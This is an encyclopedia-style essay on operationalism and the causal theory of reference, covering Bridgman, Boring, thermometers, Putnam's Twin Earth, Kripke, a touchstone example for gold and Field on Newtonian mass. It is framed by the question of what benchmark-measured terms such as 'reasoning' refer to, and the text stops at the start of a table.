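# Causal theories of reference and what measured terms such as "temperature" and "reasoning" refer to

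## Defining a quantity by its test, 1923–1955

In the philosophy of language, a causal theory of reference holds that a word like "water" or "temperature" stands for whatever has the right causal connection with the word's introduction and later use, even if everyone who uses the word has false beliefs about that thing. Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed the theory in the 1960s and 1970s, and Putnam directed it partly against operationalism, an older doctrine that a scientific term means no more than the outcome of a stated test. The disagreement matters most for words that people learn to apply by means of an instrument or an examination, such as "temperature", "intelligence" and, more recently, "reasoning" as engineers apply it to language models. Language models are computer programs that learn from very large amounts of text to produce text of their own. Engineers grade them with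 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a rule for scoring the answers.

Philosophers distinguish a word's meaning from its reference and its extension. The meaning of a word is, roughly, what a competent speaker understands by it. Its reference is its relation to the thing it stands for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (2003) describes names as somehow able to "hook on to" things in the world, as "Mount Everest" does to a particular mountain. "The brightest evening star" and "the brightest morning star" both refer to Venus, but they differ in meaning, and a person can understand both phrases without suspecting that they refer to the same thing. A general word also has an extension, which is everything the word is true of. The extension of "planet" includes Venus, Mars and all the other planets.

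Some general words name a natural kind, a group whose members share a nature that explains many of their other properties. Gold is the standard example, since its atomic make-up explains its colour and density. Realists hold that such kinds exist independently of anybody's theories, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theoretical Terms in Science* (2013). Measured terms more often name a quantity, a property such as length whose magnitudes can be ordered or compared. Realists about quantities take "length" to refer to something that exists whether or not anyone measures it, while operationalists hold that the way the word applies depends on human choices about how to measure. The Encyclopedia's *Measurement in Science* points out that mild versions of the two positions are compatible, because a choice of method could govern the use of a word that still refers to something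 independent of that choice. The strong version of operationalism, whose classic statement comes from a physicist, rules this out.

### Bridgman's sets of operations

At Harvard, Percy Bridgman studied how materials behave under pressures nearly a hundred times higher than anyone had reached before him. Every known gauge failed at those pressures, so he had to devise new ones as he broke his own records. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), it is unsurprising that someone doing this work worried about concepts in conditions where nobody could measure them. Einstein's work also prompted this worry. Before 1905, physicists had assumed that two distant events either happen at the same time or do not. Einstein's test was to send a beam of light from each event to the point midway between them and see whether the beams arrive together. The result depends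 on how the observer is moving. Bridgman thought that anyone who had asked for such a test at the start would have left room for this discovery.

In *The Logic of Modern Physics*, Bridgman (1927) turned the lesson into a rule for all concepts. He argued that a physicist who can find the length of any object knows everything about what "length" means, and so "the concept is synonymous with the corresponding set of operations". An operational definition therefore gives a term no meaning beyond the outcome of a stated test or measuring procedure.

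Bridgman's main example was length. To measure a house lot, one lays a rod along it repeatedly and counts the lengths. For a large tract of land, surveyors measure the angles between lines of sight and compute the distances, assuming that light travels in straight lines and that Euclid's geometry holds for it. For the spacing of atomic planes in a crystal, physicists put X-ray data into an equation from the wave theory of light and solve it. On Bridgman's rule, these different operations define different concepts, and each should strictly have its own name. He accepted this consequence, holding that to give a star's distance as 100,000 light years is "actually and conceptually an entire different kind of thing" from placing a goal post 100 metres away. He did let physicists use the same word for two procedures that yield the same numbers, within experimental error, over the range in which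 both work. But he defended this as a convenience, and he did not think it safe to infer from the agreement that the procedures measured the same thing.

Bridgman warned that a person measuring with a rod must correct for the rod's temperature, for its distortion by gravity, and for any magnetic or electrical force on it. This warning is hard to reconcile with the rest of his discussion. A strict reader has to treat the corrections as further clauses of the definition, and then needs a reason for choosing these clauses over others. The ordinary reason for correcting for a hot rod is that heat has stretched it, so the count of rod lengths comes out too low. But on the strict reading, there is no length for the count to fall short of until the correction is part of the definition. Physicists leave out other details, such as the exact path along which they move the rod, and Bridgman justified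 this by saying that in experience these details have made no difference to the result.

### What scientists saw in it

The doctrine got rid of disputes that nobody could settle. Newton had written of an absolute time that flows evenly "without regard to anything external", but no clock could show whether it did. Bridgman concluded that the phrase "absolute time" has no meaning, because no operation would determine the absolute time of any event, and so physicists need not argue about whether it exists. The doctrine also tied words to what people do in laboratories. Gerald Holton, a physicist and historian of science, remembered reading the book as an "electrifying experience", and he attributed its power to how clearly Bridgman stated what his readers had been trying to formulate for themselves.

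Operationists also hoped that if physicists described experience only in terms of operations that anyone could repeat, no later discovery could force them to abandon their vocabulary, and physics would have no further need of what Bridgman called "the unborn Einsteins". The psychologist Stanley Smith Stevens wrote in 1935 of a "revolution that will put an end to the possibility of revolutions". Christopher Green, a historian of psychology, thinks this hope rested on a wrong diagnosis. In *Operationism again*, he argues that the trouble in the 1920s lay less in metaphysics than in scientists' fear of another upheaval, and that science needs concepts whose meaning stays partly open so that research can discover how the world works.

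According to Green, most psychologists wanted something more modest: working rules that would make their young experimental practice respectable. Edward Tolman, who studied problem-solving in rats, treated hunger in terms of the time since the animal's last feeding. Other experimenters could check and reproduce that time, but not a report of how hungry a rat feels. In *Cumulative Record*, B. F. Skinner described operationism as the practice of talking about one's observations, the procedures for making them, the logical and mathematical steps between statements, "and nothing else". He thought most of operationism's contribution so far had come from those last three words.

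### Boring's tests

Four years before Bridgman's book, another Harvard man had treated intelligence in much the same way. Psychologists had tested American soldiers during the First World War, and their finding that the average adult had a "mental age" of about fourteen caused public alarm. One of the critics was the journalist Walter Lippmann (1922), who denied in *The Mystery Of The "A" Men* that an intelligence test is a measure like a foot rule. He argued that people had learned to isolate length and weight wherever these occur, in soldiers or bricks or molecules of chlorine, and implied that nobody had learned to isolate intelligence in this way.

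In *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* (1923), Boring argued from patterns in test scores. When many people take an intelligence test, their scores vary widely, and each person's score hardly changes on a retest, however hard they try. A different test ranks the same people in approximately the same order. Children's scores rise until about age fourteen, on average, while their rank within the group tends to stay the same. Boring wrote that these facts mean, in the first place, that "intelligence is what the tests test". He called this definition narrow and regretted that psychologists had not chosen a more technical word. He offered it as a starting point until further observation allowed them to extend it.

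Boring extended this definition within a few paragraphs. An intelligence test is a battery of smaller tests, such as arithmetic or verbal relations, which correlate with one another less closely than whole batteries do. Boring reported that psychologists explained this by supposing that each small test draws partly on a special ability and partly on a "common factor" present in all of them. Adding up the scores cancels out the special abilities and leaves the common factor. He identified intelligence with that factor and compared it to power in physics, the amount of work done in a given time. He concluded that there is no test for pure intelligence, and that one can measure intelligence roughly but not very finely. These remarks do not fit the slogan, because if intelligence simply were the score, every test would be pure and every measurement exact. Boring still defined intelligence by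 the scores, but he had begun to describe it as something behind them.

The definition was still useful in argument. Critics complained that timed tests were unfair to people who work slowly but accurately. Boring answered that if intelligence is like power, such people have less of it, and that their accuracy is a special ability "which is not intelligence as the tests test it". He thus treated what critics saw as a fault in the test as a fact about the people who took it. He may have been right about slow workers, but a critic who thought the tests put too much weight on speed needed a notion of intelligence other than the tested one, and the definition allowed none.

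### A bath and two thermometers

A thermometer brings out the general point. Suppose that a physicist introduces the word "temperature" by means of a mercury thermometer. She marks the level of the mercury in melting ice as 0 and its level in boiling water as 100, and divides the stretch between them into a hundred equal parts. Then she lays it down that the temperature of a thing is the number beside the top of the column once the column has come to rest in it. She lowers the thermometer into a warm bath and the column stops at 50. Could the procedure have given the wrong answer? The operational definition settles the matter as follows:

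1. The temperature of the bath is the reading that the mercury procedure yields there.
2. The procedure gives a wrong answer only if its reading differs from the temperature of the bath.
3. So the procedure gives a wrong answer only if its reading differs from its reading.

The condition in the last line can never hold. A physicist may misread the scale, take out the thermometer too soon, or use a cracked tube, and an operationalist can admit all of these as failures to carry out the procedure. But the physicist cannot find that the procedure, carried out faithfully, gives the wrong temperature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on operationalism reports that the philosopher Donald Gillies drew this conclusion for measurement in general. If a method completely defines a concept, the method is valid by convention, and there is no point in asking whether it is valid.

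Suppose she makes a second thermometer in the same way, with alcohol instead of mercury. The two agree at 0 and 100, because she marked them so, but not in between. According to a table in Hasok Chang's *Inventing Temperature*, when the mercury thermometer reads 50, the alcohol one reads 44, and one filled with water would read 26. A strict operationalist has to say that these readings do not conflict, even though it seems that at most one of them can be the temperature of the bath. Each liquid makes a different operation, and each operation defines a different concept, so the bath has a mercury-temperature of 50 and an alcohol-temperature of 44, much as a person has a height and a weight. Bridgman allowed one word to be kept for convenience when operations agree within experimental error over the range they share, but these readings differ by far more than that.

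It is then hard to say what "a better thermometer" could mean. No instrument can measure mercury-temperature better than the mercury thermometer, and an instrument that gives a different number measures a different quantity. An operationalist can still prefer one thermometer to another because it is cheaper, gives less scattered readings, or works in hotter places. The physicist Ernst Mach, writing before Bridgman, held that until scientists choose a standard liquid, there is no fact about which liquid expands most evenly as temperature rises, and that they may choose the standard for the simplicity of the resulting laws. These are all good reasons for choosing an instrument, but none is that its readings come closer to the temperature.

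Bridgman considered a similar case himself. In discussing thermodynamics in *The Logic of Modern Physics*, he imagined two thermometers, one with a silvered bulb and one with a blackened bulb, hanging in a garden on a bright day, and noted that they read differently. He proposed shielding the bulbs from the sun, then worried that the shield would warm up too, and finally described the special conditions, deep inside a large body at an even temperature, in which the two would agree. For a turbulent fluid, where large and small thermometers give different figures, he said that physicists "more or less arbitrarily" select one as the true temperature. His remark about turbulent fluids is what his doctrine requires. His search for a place where silvered and blackened bulbs agree is harder to reconcile with it, because someone who thought the two readings measured separate quantities would have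 no reason to look for one.

### From definition to indicator

An early objection came from L. J. Russell, who asked in a 1928 review of the book where the multiplication of concepts would end. If a ruler and a surveyor's triangulation give different concepts of length, then so do two rulers, or one ruler at two different times. Green considers this objection decisive, and against the literal doctrine it probably is. An operationalist could reply that operations come in types, and that two uses of one ruler belong to the same type. But then someone must say which differences matter to the type. The natural answer is to ignore differences that leave the length the same, and that presupposes length. The philosopher Carl Hempel feared for the unity of science, writing that on Bridgman's rule concepts of length and temperature would multiply in a way that was "theoretically endless". Wilson,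 in *A Note on Operationism*, makes a similar complaint using thermometers. Scientists use a platinum resistance thermometer where a mercury one will not work, and it seems plain that they have added a criterion for temperature and kept the same concept.

The doctrine's supporters also qualified it. Bridgman conceded in 1938 that his claim that a concept is synonymous with its operations went too far when taken out of context, and in 1953 he complained that he had "created a Frankenstein". Skinner wrote that the claim "cannot be taken literally" and that nobody had replaced it with an equally explicit and satisfactory statement. Stevens allowed that discoveries could improve an operational definition. As Green reads him, Tolman treated hours without food as a sign of hunger rather than a definition of it, just as high blood pressure is a fallible sign of anger. By the 1950s psychologists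 were recommending several measures of each attribute, hoping that the measures would converge, and in 1955 Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl gave them an account of what it means for a test to measure the attribute its makers have in mind. Green replies that the measures have nothing to converge on unless there is a concept apart from the operations. Nobody learns anything when a thermometer in the mouth and a tape measure round the belly both read 37.

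Hempel added that theories sometimes show the original criterion for a term to be only approximately right, which the lecture notes *Operationism* list among his reasons for rejecting the doctrine. Defining temperature by the mercury reading rules this out, because a scientist who says that the mercury column gives the temperature only approximately must be talking about something other than the reading. Yet the physicist with the bath introduced the word with that thermometer, and without it she may have known almost nothing about temperature. What must a term be like for the test that introduced it to be inaccurate?

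## Kripke and Putnam on tests that point without defining, 1962–1975

Doctors diagnosed polio by its symptoms before anyone knew what caused it. After they traced the disease to a virus, they said that some patients who had shown all the symptoms but had not carried the virus had never had polio. In *Brains and Behavior* (1965), a paper he had read to a scientific meeting in December 1961, Putnam used this case to argue that people can use a test to apply a word without defining the word by that test.

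Putnam's opponents were the logical behaviourists, who treated words for mental states much as Bridgman treated "length". They held that to say someone is in pain is to say something about how that person behaves or would behave, such as wincing or crying out. Norman Malcolm took a related view of dreams, writing in a 1959 book that the criterion of a person's having had a dream is that he tells one on waking. Malcolm concluded that physiologists who proposed to detect dreams from eye movements would be replacing the old concept with a new one. A strict operationalist says the same about a new thermometer. Putnam replied to Malcolm in "Dreaming and 'Depth Grammar'" (1962) and discussed the habit of calling every new criterion a change of meaning. He returned to that habit with the disease cases in "Brains and Behavior".

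Putnam proposed explaining a disease name such as "polio" as "the disease that is normally responsible for" a list of symptoms. This leaves open whether the disease has one cause or several. It also allows doctors to discover that a patient with all the symptoms does not have the disease, or that a patient with none of them does. He objected to the view that "polio" once meant only the presence of certain symptoms and changed its meaning when doctors adopted the virus as their criterion. On that view, doctors who had said "I believe polio is caused by a virus" would have been wrong, because some of what they called polio had no such cause. A doctor who said of a patient with every textbook symptom "I believe this may not be a case of polio" would have been contradicting himself, although many doctors said such things and later doctors thought them right.

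His other example was multiple sclerosis, whose cause nobody knew. If researchers found a virus behind nearly all cases, they could use it to learn that the disease has quite different symptoms in a colder climate. They could also describe a world in which the disease never produces its usual symptoms. Nobody in that world could have introduced the name the way doctors actually did, but the disease would still exist. Putnam wrote that "causes are not logical constructions out of their effects", and he warned against confusing what must be true for people to talk about a thing as they do with what must be true for the thing to exist.

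The choice between the two kinds of definition still matters in medicine. Maung writes in *To What Do Psychiatric Diagnoses Refer?* that diagnostic manuals define psychiatric disorders as clusters of symptoms, while some textbooks treat the same terms as names for the causes of those symptoms.

### Fixing a reference and giving a synonym

Putnam still gave disease names a definition, one that included the disease's cause. Saul Kripke broke more sharply with definitions in lectures he gave at Princeton in 1970 and published in 1972 as *Naming and Necessity*. He distinguished two ways of explaining a word. One is to give a synonym, such as "unmarried man" for "bachelor". The other is to fix the word's reference, which means using a description, a sample or a test to pick out what the word stands for, without making the word mean the same as the description.

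In Kripke's example, someone introduces "one metre" as the length of a certain stick at a certain moment. The stick might have been longer than a metre at that moment, as it would have been if somebody had heated it. Saying so would make no sense if "one metre" were a synonym for "the length of that stick at that moment". The person who introduced the word used the stick to pick out a particular length, and keeps using the word for that length even when describing situations in which the stick is longer or shorter. This supplies the reason Bridgman lacked for correcting a hot measuring rod, because the rod has stretched while the length it was meant to mark has stayed the same.

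A word used in this way is a rigid designator, Kripke's term for an expression that refers to the same thing in every possible world in which it refers to anything. A possible world is a complete way things could have been. "Richard Nixon" is rigid, but "the winner of the 1968 election" is not, because it would have referred to someone else if someone else had won.

Kripke applied the distinction to heat. He suggested that people fix the reference of "heat" by a sensation, so that the word refers to whatever gives us that feeling. The feeling is not part of what heat is, since heat could have existed in a world where no creature had nerves. If our nerves had worked differently, so that hot things gave us the feeling that cold things now do, heat would have felt different but would still have been heat. Physicists later discovered that heat is the motion of molecules. If "heat" rigidly names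 that phenomenon, heat could not have been anything else, even though it took experiments to establish this. The sensation is therefore a kind of test for heat, and it can mislead. A feverish person may shiver in a warm room, but this does not change what "heat" refers to.

The metre example does not quite answer the question about the inaccurate test, however. The stick might have had a different length when the word was introduced, but the namer could not have been wrong to call it one metre long, because the word names whatever length it actually had then. A test can be wrong about the samples used to introduce a word only if there are many samples and the word stands for something that most of them share. Kripke allowed for this with gold, which he took to be the substance that almost all the original samples are made of. Putnam developed the idea in much more detail.

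### Twin Earth in 1750

Putnam (1975), in *The meaning of 'meaning'*, began with two assumptions that he thought nearly all earlier philosophers had shared: that knowing the meaning of a word is being in a certain psychological state, and that a word's meaning determines its extension. If both are true, two people in exactly the same psychological state must use a word for the same things. Putnam used the example of an imaginary planet to show that two such people can use the same word for different things.

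Twin Earth resembles Earth in almost every way, and people there speak English. The liquid in its rivers and taps looks and tastes like water and quenches thirst, but it is not H₂O. Its chemical formula is long, and Putnam shortened it to XYZ. The inhabitants call the liquid "water". Visitors from Earth would at first assume the word meant the same on both planets, and would correct themselves once a chemist had examined the liquid.

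Putnam then moved the story back to 1750, when nobody on either planet could have told the two liquids apart. He imagined an Earth speaker, Oscar₁, and a counterpart on Twin Earth, Oscar₂, who share every belief, feeling and thought. On Putnam's account, Oscar₁'s word "water" already referred to H₂O and Oscar₂'s to XYZ, so the words had different extensions even though the speakers' psychological states were the same. He concluded that "'meanings' just ain't in the head". Philosophers call this position externalism, the view that what a term refers to depends partly on the world outside its users' heads.

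Reference also depends on other speakers. Putnam said that he could not tell an elm from a beech and that his concepts of the two trees were exactly the same. Yet when he said "elm" he was talking about elms, because he relied on other people who could tell the difference. He called this the division of linguistic labour. One person may wear a gold ring, another may sell it and a third may be able to establish whether it is gold, but all three use "gold" for the same metal. In *Meaning and reference*, a shorter version of the argument, Putnam (1973) had already hypothesised that every linguistic community divides the work in this way for at least some of its words. A person can therefore use a term correctly without being able to carry out any test for it.

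Putnam held that a sample sets a standard for "water" only if it is the same liquid as most of what speakers have called water before. A teacher who points to a glass and says "this liquid is called water" takes this for granted. If the glass turns out to hold gin, she withdraws the lesson rather than concluding that gin is a sort of water. Putnam used this account of teaching to answer the objection that "water" in 1750 was true of both liquids and that chemists later narrowed it.

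Putnam treated "the same liquid" as a theoretical relation, meaning that it may take any amount of scientific work to find out whether two liquids stand in it, and that later work can overturn the answer. More generally, a thing must bear the same-nature relation to the original samples to fall under the term. Putnam allowed that which properties matter for sameness depends partly on people's interests. A traveller in 1750 would have taken XYZ for the same liquid as the contents of Lake Michigan, while a traveller in 1850 would have known it was different. Speakers had learned more about which liquids were water, but the word's meaning had not changed.

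### Two readings of "this is water"

The teacher's sentence can carry over to other possible worlds in two ways. Suppose that the glass on her table holds H₂O in the actual world, and that in another world, W, the glass on her table holds XYZ. Putnam wrote out the two readings, which he numbered (1′) and (2′):

- (1′) In every world, a thing is water if and only if it is the same liquid as what "this" refers to *in that world*.
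- (2′) In every world, a thing is water if and only if it is the same liquid as what "this" refers to *in the actual world*.

On the first reading, water is H₂O here and XYZ in W. On the second, the glass in W contains no water, although people there call the liquid "water". Putnam adopted the second reading and observed that it makes "water" rigid in Kripke's sense. He compared such words to "I" and "here", whose reference depends on who uses them and where. On his account, water is whatever is the same liquid as the stuff around *here*. He regarded this comparison and Kripke's rigidity as "but two ways of making the same point". Not everyone accepts that the two men held the same theory. *Externalism without Essentialism*, for instance, distinguishes their views partly on the ground that Putnam was concerned only with possibilities that the laws of nature allow.

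The same choice arises when a test replaces pointing. Putnam imagined someone who can recognise water by certain procedures but does not yet know its structure. He held that an operational definition based on those procedures "is simply a way of pointing out a standard", and that to be water is to be the same liquid as the normal members of the local stuff that passes. An operationalist would say instead that a thing is water if and only if it passes. On Putnam's view, a liquid can pass the test without being water in two ways. It may come from somewhere else and differ from everything that passes here, as XYZ does, or it may be local but differ in structure from the rest of the local stuff that passes. The second possibility is the one that matters for measurement, because it means a test can be wrong even about local samples available to its inventors.

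Putnam also accepted Kripke's conclusion about necessity. Once people have discovered that water is H₂O, no possible world counts as one in which water is something else, though they can still imagine evidence that would convince them they were wrong. The argument about tests needs only the weaker claim that the actual samples, together with whatever most of them share, determine which other actual things the word applies to.

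### Archimedes and the false gold

Putnam tested the account by imagining a piece of metal, X, that nobody in Archimedes' day could have distinguished from gold, though a modern laboratory could do so easily. Archimedes would have called X *chrysos*, the Greek word for gold, and on Putnam's view he would have been wrong. To call something gold was to say that it had the same hidden structure as normal pieces of local gold, whatever that structure was, and X did not have it. An operationalist must say instead that "gold" has meant something different in each period, because it meant whatever passed the tests then in use. On that account, X was gold for the Greeks and is not gold now, even though the metal has not changed.

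Many people ask who is to say that Archimedes would have been wrong in this case. Putnam answered that we are, using the best theory we have. Someone may object that judging Archimedes by our theory is as arbitrary as judging him by the theories of Neanderthals. Putnam replied that extension depends on truth, so anyone who doubts that a Greek sentence about X was simply true or false should stop speaking of extensions altogether, which is more than the objection's supporters intend. Such a person can say, following John Dewey, that Archimedes had good warrant for calling X gold and that we do not. But he cannot reasonably keep the notion of extension and tie it to each period's tests.

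This does not refute the thoroughgoing sceptic about truth, as Putnam more or less admitted. He believed that only the realist view explains how scientists with different theories can understand one another's results, but he said that arguing for it was not his task in that paper. He concluded only that if people want to talk about what a word was true of before anyone could check, they have to accept that the answer may depend on facts that nobody then knew.

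Putnam also denied that Archimedes' error would have been undetectable even in principle. In many situations, X would have behaved differently from the rest of what Archimedes called gold. It might have separated into two metals when melted, conducted electricity differently, or vaporised at another temperature. Archimedes had none of the theory, but he could have noticed these differences if he had watched the experiments. They would not have proved that X was something else, but they would have given him a reason to suspect it. Putnam added that some truths can never be verified, such as the claim that there are infinitely many binary stars, if it is true.

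The account depends most heavily on a claim about what speakers intend. Archimedes might have watched the experiments and replied that X had the colour and weight of gold, and that nothing more was needed to be gold. If he used the word that way, X was *chrysos*. Boring gave the same kind of answer to the critics of timed tests. A person who keeps to that answer has given the word an operational definition, which Putnam's theory allows. Putnam granted that nobody can be certain about ancient Greek, but he thought there was no serious doubt about words like "gold" in modern English. He offered no survey of speakers to support this, only examples in which he expected his readers to agree with him.

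Putnam doubted that people keep to such answers for long. He called words with a single defining condition "one-criterion" words and gave "hunter", one who hunts, as an example. Outside such cases, he thought, words that start with one criterion tend strongly to acquire a use like that of "gold". He thought this was true even of "paediatrician", since paediatricians could turn out to be Martian spies and not doctors. Boring's paper fits the pattern, since he soon moved from his slogan to a common factor behind the scores.

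### How a test introduces a term

Putnam scattered the parts of this mechanism over many pages. Together they come to four conditions under which a test gives a word its reference without defining it:

1. Speakers apply the test to things around them, and some of those things pass.
2. Most of the things that pass share a nature, and having that nature is what normally makes a thing pass.
3. The speakers intend the word for whatever has the same nature as these normal samples, and not for whatever passes the test.
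4. Later speakers take the word over from earlier ones, intending to use it for the same thing.

When these conditions hold, the word applies to a thing if and only if it has the same nature as the normal samples, whether or not anyone knows what that nature is. Putnam (1970), in *Is Semantics Possible?*, tried out a definition of this sort for "lemon": something that belongs to a natural kind whose normal members have yellow peel, a tart taste and so on. A green lemon is still a lemon on that definition, because it belongs to the kind even though it is not a normal member.

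The causal clause in the second condition rules out properties that the samples share by accident. If all the samples happened to come from the same hillside, that shared origin would not be why they passed the test, and the word would not refer to things from the hillside. The condition can also fail, as when the samples fall into two large groups, like the two minerals called jade. When the samples have nothing in common below the surface, Putnam let their surface features determine what the word refers to.

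To see how the conditions work, suppose that the assayers of a town without chemistry test yellow metal by rubbing it on a dark stone, called a touchstone, and judging the colour of the streak. They call whatever passes "gold". Of 1,500 pieces, 1,000 pass. Of these, 960 have the same atomic make-up, and the other 40 are an alloy that leaves the same streak. Of the 500 that fail, 25 have the same make-up as the 960 but carry a coating that spoils the streak. The operationalist and the causal theorist disagree about the 40 alloy pieces and the 25 coated ones, and agree about the other 1,435.

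| Result and nature of the pieces | Number | Operationalist | Causal theorist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass and share the nature | 960 | Gold | Gold |
| Pass but differ in nature | 40 | Gold, by definition | Not gold; the test let them in by mistake |
| Fail but share the nature | 25 | Not gold, by definition | Gold; the test missed them |
| Fail and differ in nature | 475 | Not gold | Not gold |

For the causal theorist, then, the touchstone gives 65 wrong results, meaning results that don't match the nature of the thing tested. An assayer can get a wrong result in this sense even when carrying out the procedure perfectly. For the operationalist, the only errors are mistakes in carrying out the test or reading its result.

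Suppose someone learns to test gold by weighing it in air and then in water, which gives its density. This test passes 975 of the 985 pieces that share the nature, along with 5 pieces of something else. It makes 15 errors, compared with 65 for the touchstone, so the causal theorist calls it an improvement. He means that both tests were for the same thing and that the new one matches the natures of the pieces more often. The operationalist must say that the town now has two concepts, as he did about the mercury and alcohol thermometers, so he cannot say that the second test is right more often.

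Agreement with the original test is therefore a poor way to grade a new one. A perfect test would give a different result from the touchstone on 65 pieces. An assayer who graded it against the touchstone would count those results as mistakes, and he would give full marks to any test that reproduced the touchstone's errors. The touchstone settled what "gold" refers to because most of what passed it was gold, but it can still be wrong about any particular piece.

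The townspeople cannot look at atoms, so they must learn about the 40 unusual pieces in the way Archimedes could have learned about X. They melt the pieces, hammer them and drop them in acid, and in trial after trial the same 40 behave differently from the other 960. An operationalist can accept all these results, define a further term by the whole set of trials, and report how far its extension overlaps with that of the first. But when the assayers take back what they said about the 40, he would have to say that they are changing the subject, while they would say that they are correcting a mistake. As with polio, Putnam's evidence is that the assayers' description fits what people say and do. This is good evidence about words such as "gold", but it doesn't show how many other words work the same way.

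### From kinds to quantities

A piece of metal is either gold or not gold, but a measured quantity comes in amounts. Putnam had already addressed one quantity, length, in "Brains and Behavior". He described it as a theoretical magnitude, like electrical charge, that people can measure in a virtually unlimited number of ways, none of which defines it exactly. He illustrated this with a classroom puzzle in which everything doubles in length overnight. If length is a relation to a measuring rod, the story contradicts itself, because the rods have doubled too and the relation has not changed. Putnam replied that people would notice the doubling. If the speed of light had stayed the same, for example, light would take twice as long to cross a room, so it would seem to have slowed to half its speed. Measuring rods can all be wrong at once because length is involved in many laws besides those that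 govern the rods.

In "Explanation and Reference" (1973), Putnam explained how a word for a physical magnitude gets its reference. He imagined standing beside Benjamin Franklin during the kite experiment. Franklin tells him that "electricity" is a physical quantity that behaves in some ways like a liquid, collects in clouds, flows to the ground as lightning, and runs along the kite string. This description is only roughly right, but it singles out a magnitude by its effects. Putnam called this occasion an introducing event. His later uses of the word refer to the same magnitude because they trace back to that event, even if he forgets it. He can also teach the word to someone else using a few facts that would not single out anything on their own, and the pupil's use is then linked through Putnam's to Franklin's.

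Franklin's description therefore plays the same role as the samples do for gold. The magnitude is whatever is responsible for these effects in roughly this way, and physicists can later discover that much else in the description was false. People with different theories of electricity can still disagree about the same thing, which they could not do if each theory defined the word.

For a test to introduce a quantity term, however, the four conditions need two additions. First, the magnitudes must be ordered, meaning that for any two bodies with the quantity, either one has more or they have equal amounts. Second, the readings must depend causally on the magnitudes, so that if a body had had more of the quantity, with everything else the same, its reading would have been higher. A correlation between readings and magnitudes is not enough, because both might depend on some third thing.

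A simple formula expresses the second addition. Let *q* be the amount of the quantity in a body, *z* everything else that affects the instrument, and *r* the reading. Then

*r* = *f*(*q*, *z*),

where *r* rises with *q* as long as *z* stays fixed. An instrument goes wrong when *z* varies. It may then give a higher reading for the body that has less of the quantity, and this is an error whatever units people have chosen. Once they have also agreed on a scale, each amount *q* corresponds to a correct value *m*, and the error of a single reading is *r* − *m*. An operationalist defines *m* as *r*, so for him the error is always zero.

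An electroscope is an example. Two strips of gold leaf hang side by side from a metal rod with a plate at the top. Charge placed on the plate spreads to the leaves, which repel each other and open wider the more charge there is. Suppose that an experimenter introduces the term "charge" by means of the angle between the leaves. If she then holds a charged glass rod near the plate without touching it, the glass rod draws charge of one sign to the plate and drives charge of the other sign into the leaves. The leaves open, although the electroscope as a whole has gained no charge. On the causal account, this reading is wrong if "charge" names the total charge on the instrument. She can shield the electroscope from nearby charged objects, or work out how much they disturb it and correct for that. Either method makes the reading depend less on *z*, so that differences between readings reflect differences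 in *q* more faithfully. Bridgman's list of corrections for the measuring rod had the same purpose.

This account assumes that one cause of a reading is the quantity being measured and the others are disturbances, but the reading does not establish which is which. The angle of an electroscope's leaves depends on the voltage between them and their surroundings as well as on their charge. A flash of lightning depends on several electrical magnitudes, and Franklin might have been naming any of them.

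## Which quantity does a test point to? Objections from 1973 onwards

A zookeeper points at an animal and tells a child, "We call that a tiger." The animal is also a Siberian tiger, a cat and a mammal, and pointing does not show which kind the word stands for. Philosophers call this the qua problem, after the Latin word for "as", because the zookeeper has to mean the animal as a tiger and not as a mammal. Raatikainen (2007), in *Theories of Reference and the Philosophy of Science*, counts it among the main objections that philosophers of science have raised against the causal theory. A test raises the problem in two ways, because the thing tested has many properties and the reading has many causes.

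A bag of flour on a digital kitchen scale presses on the plate and bends a metal bar. The bending stretches a thin strip glued to the bar, which changes the strip's electrical resistance, and a circuit turns that change into a number. If a cook introduces the word "heft" for whatever the scale measures, "heft" could refer to the flour's mass, the force with which it presses on the plate, the bend in the bar or the resistance of the strip. Each of these is a cause of the number, and more of any of them would have made the number higher, so the requirement that readings depend causally on the quantity is not enough to determine which one "heft" refers to.

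The cook could separate two of the links, mass and force, by taking her scale to the Moon. The flour would have the same mass there but press on the plate with about a sixth of the force, so the scale would give a lower number. In her kitchen, mass and force rise and fall together, so we can't tell from her past use of the scale which one she has been calling "heft".

Physicists can also describe a cause at several scales. Galileo used the word "heaviness" for whatever makes bodies fall, and Rivat (2025), in *How Theoretical Terms Effectively Refer*, asks what the word referred to. It might have been a property of the falling body, a force between the body and the Earth, the curvature of space-time, or a collection of gravitons, the hypothetical particles that would carry gravity. Galileo could not tell these apart with his experiments.

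Putnam had already conceded that people's interests help determine which properties make two samples the same liquid, because importance "is an interest-relative notion". Usually the important properties are what the liquid is made of and how its parts are arranged. But "water" may mean chemically pure water in one conversation and the contents of Lake Michigan, impurities included, in another. Someone using XYZ as water may even call it water.

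This concession weakens the theory less than it may seem to, because people's interests help to choose which property a word stands for but do not settle how much of that property a thing has. A cook who wants to know how much flour she has will use "heft" for mass, but she cannot then decide that a 480-gram bag holds 500 grams. Interests help much less when people have not yet distinguished two quantities, because it is hard to see how anyone could have wanted to measure one rather than the other.

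### Newton's "mass"

In *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973), the philosopher Hartry Field argued that this had happened with Newton's word "mass". Einstein's theory of relativity distinguishes two quantities where Newton had one. A body's proper mass, also called its rest mass, is the mass it has for an observer moving along with it, and every observer can agree on that figure. Its relativistic mass is greater for observers who see it moving faster. If *m* is the proper mass, *v* the body's speed and *c* the speed of light, the relativistic mass *M* is

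*M* = *m* / √(1 − *v*²/*c*²).

Newton's physics assumed that a body's momentum is its mass multiplied by its velocity, and that its mass is the same whoever measures it. Relativistic mass satisfies the first assumption and proper mass satisfies the second, but no quantity satisfies both. Field concluded that there is no fact about which of the two Newton was referring to. As the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises his view, "mass" as Newtonians used it partially refers to both. A term partially refers when it stands indeterminately for two or more things that its users had not told apart.

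Field could still say that many Newtonian sentences were true. On his account, a sentence containing "mass" is true if it is true on both readings, and false if it is false on both. "This cannonball has more mass than that musket ball" is true on both readings when the two are lying on a table. "A body has the same mass for every observer" is true of proper mass and false of relativistic mass, so it is neither true nor false.

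The difference between the two quantities grows with speed. At 30 metres per second, about the speed of a car on a motorway, *v*²/*c*² is about 1 part in 10¹⁴, and the relativistic mass exceeds the proper mass by half of that, or 5 parts in 10¹⁵. At six tenths of the speed of light, the square root in the formula is √(1 − 0.36) = 0.8, so *M* is *m*/0.8, or 25 per cent more than *m*.

| Speed | Relativistic mass of a body with a proper mass of 1 kg |
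|---|---|
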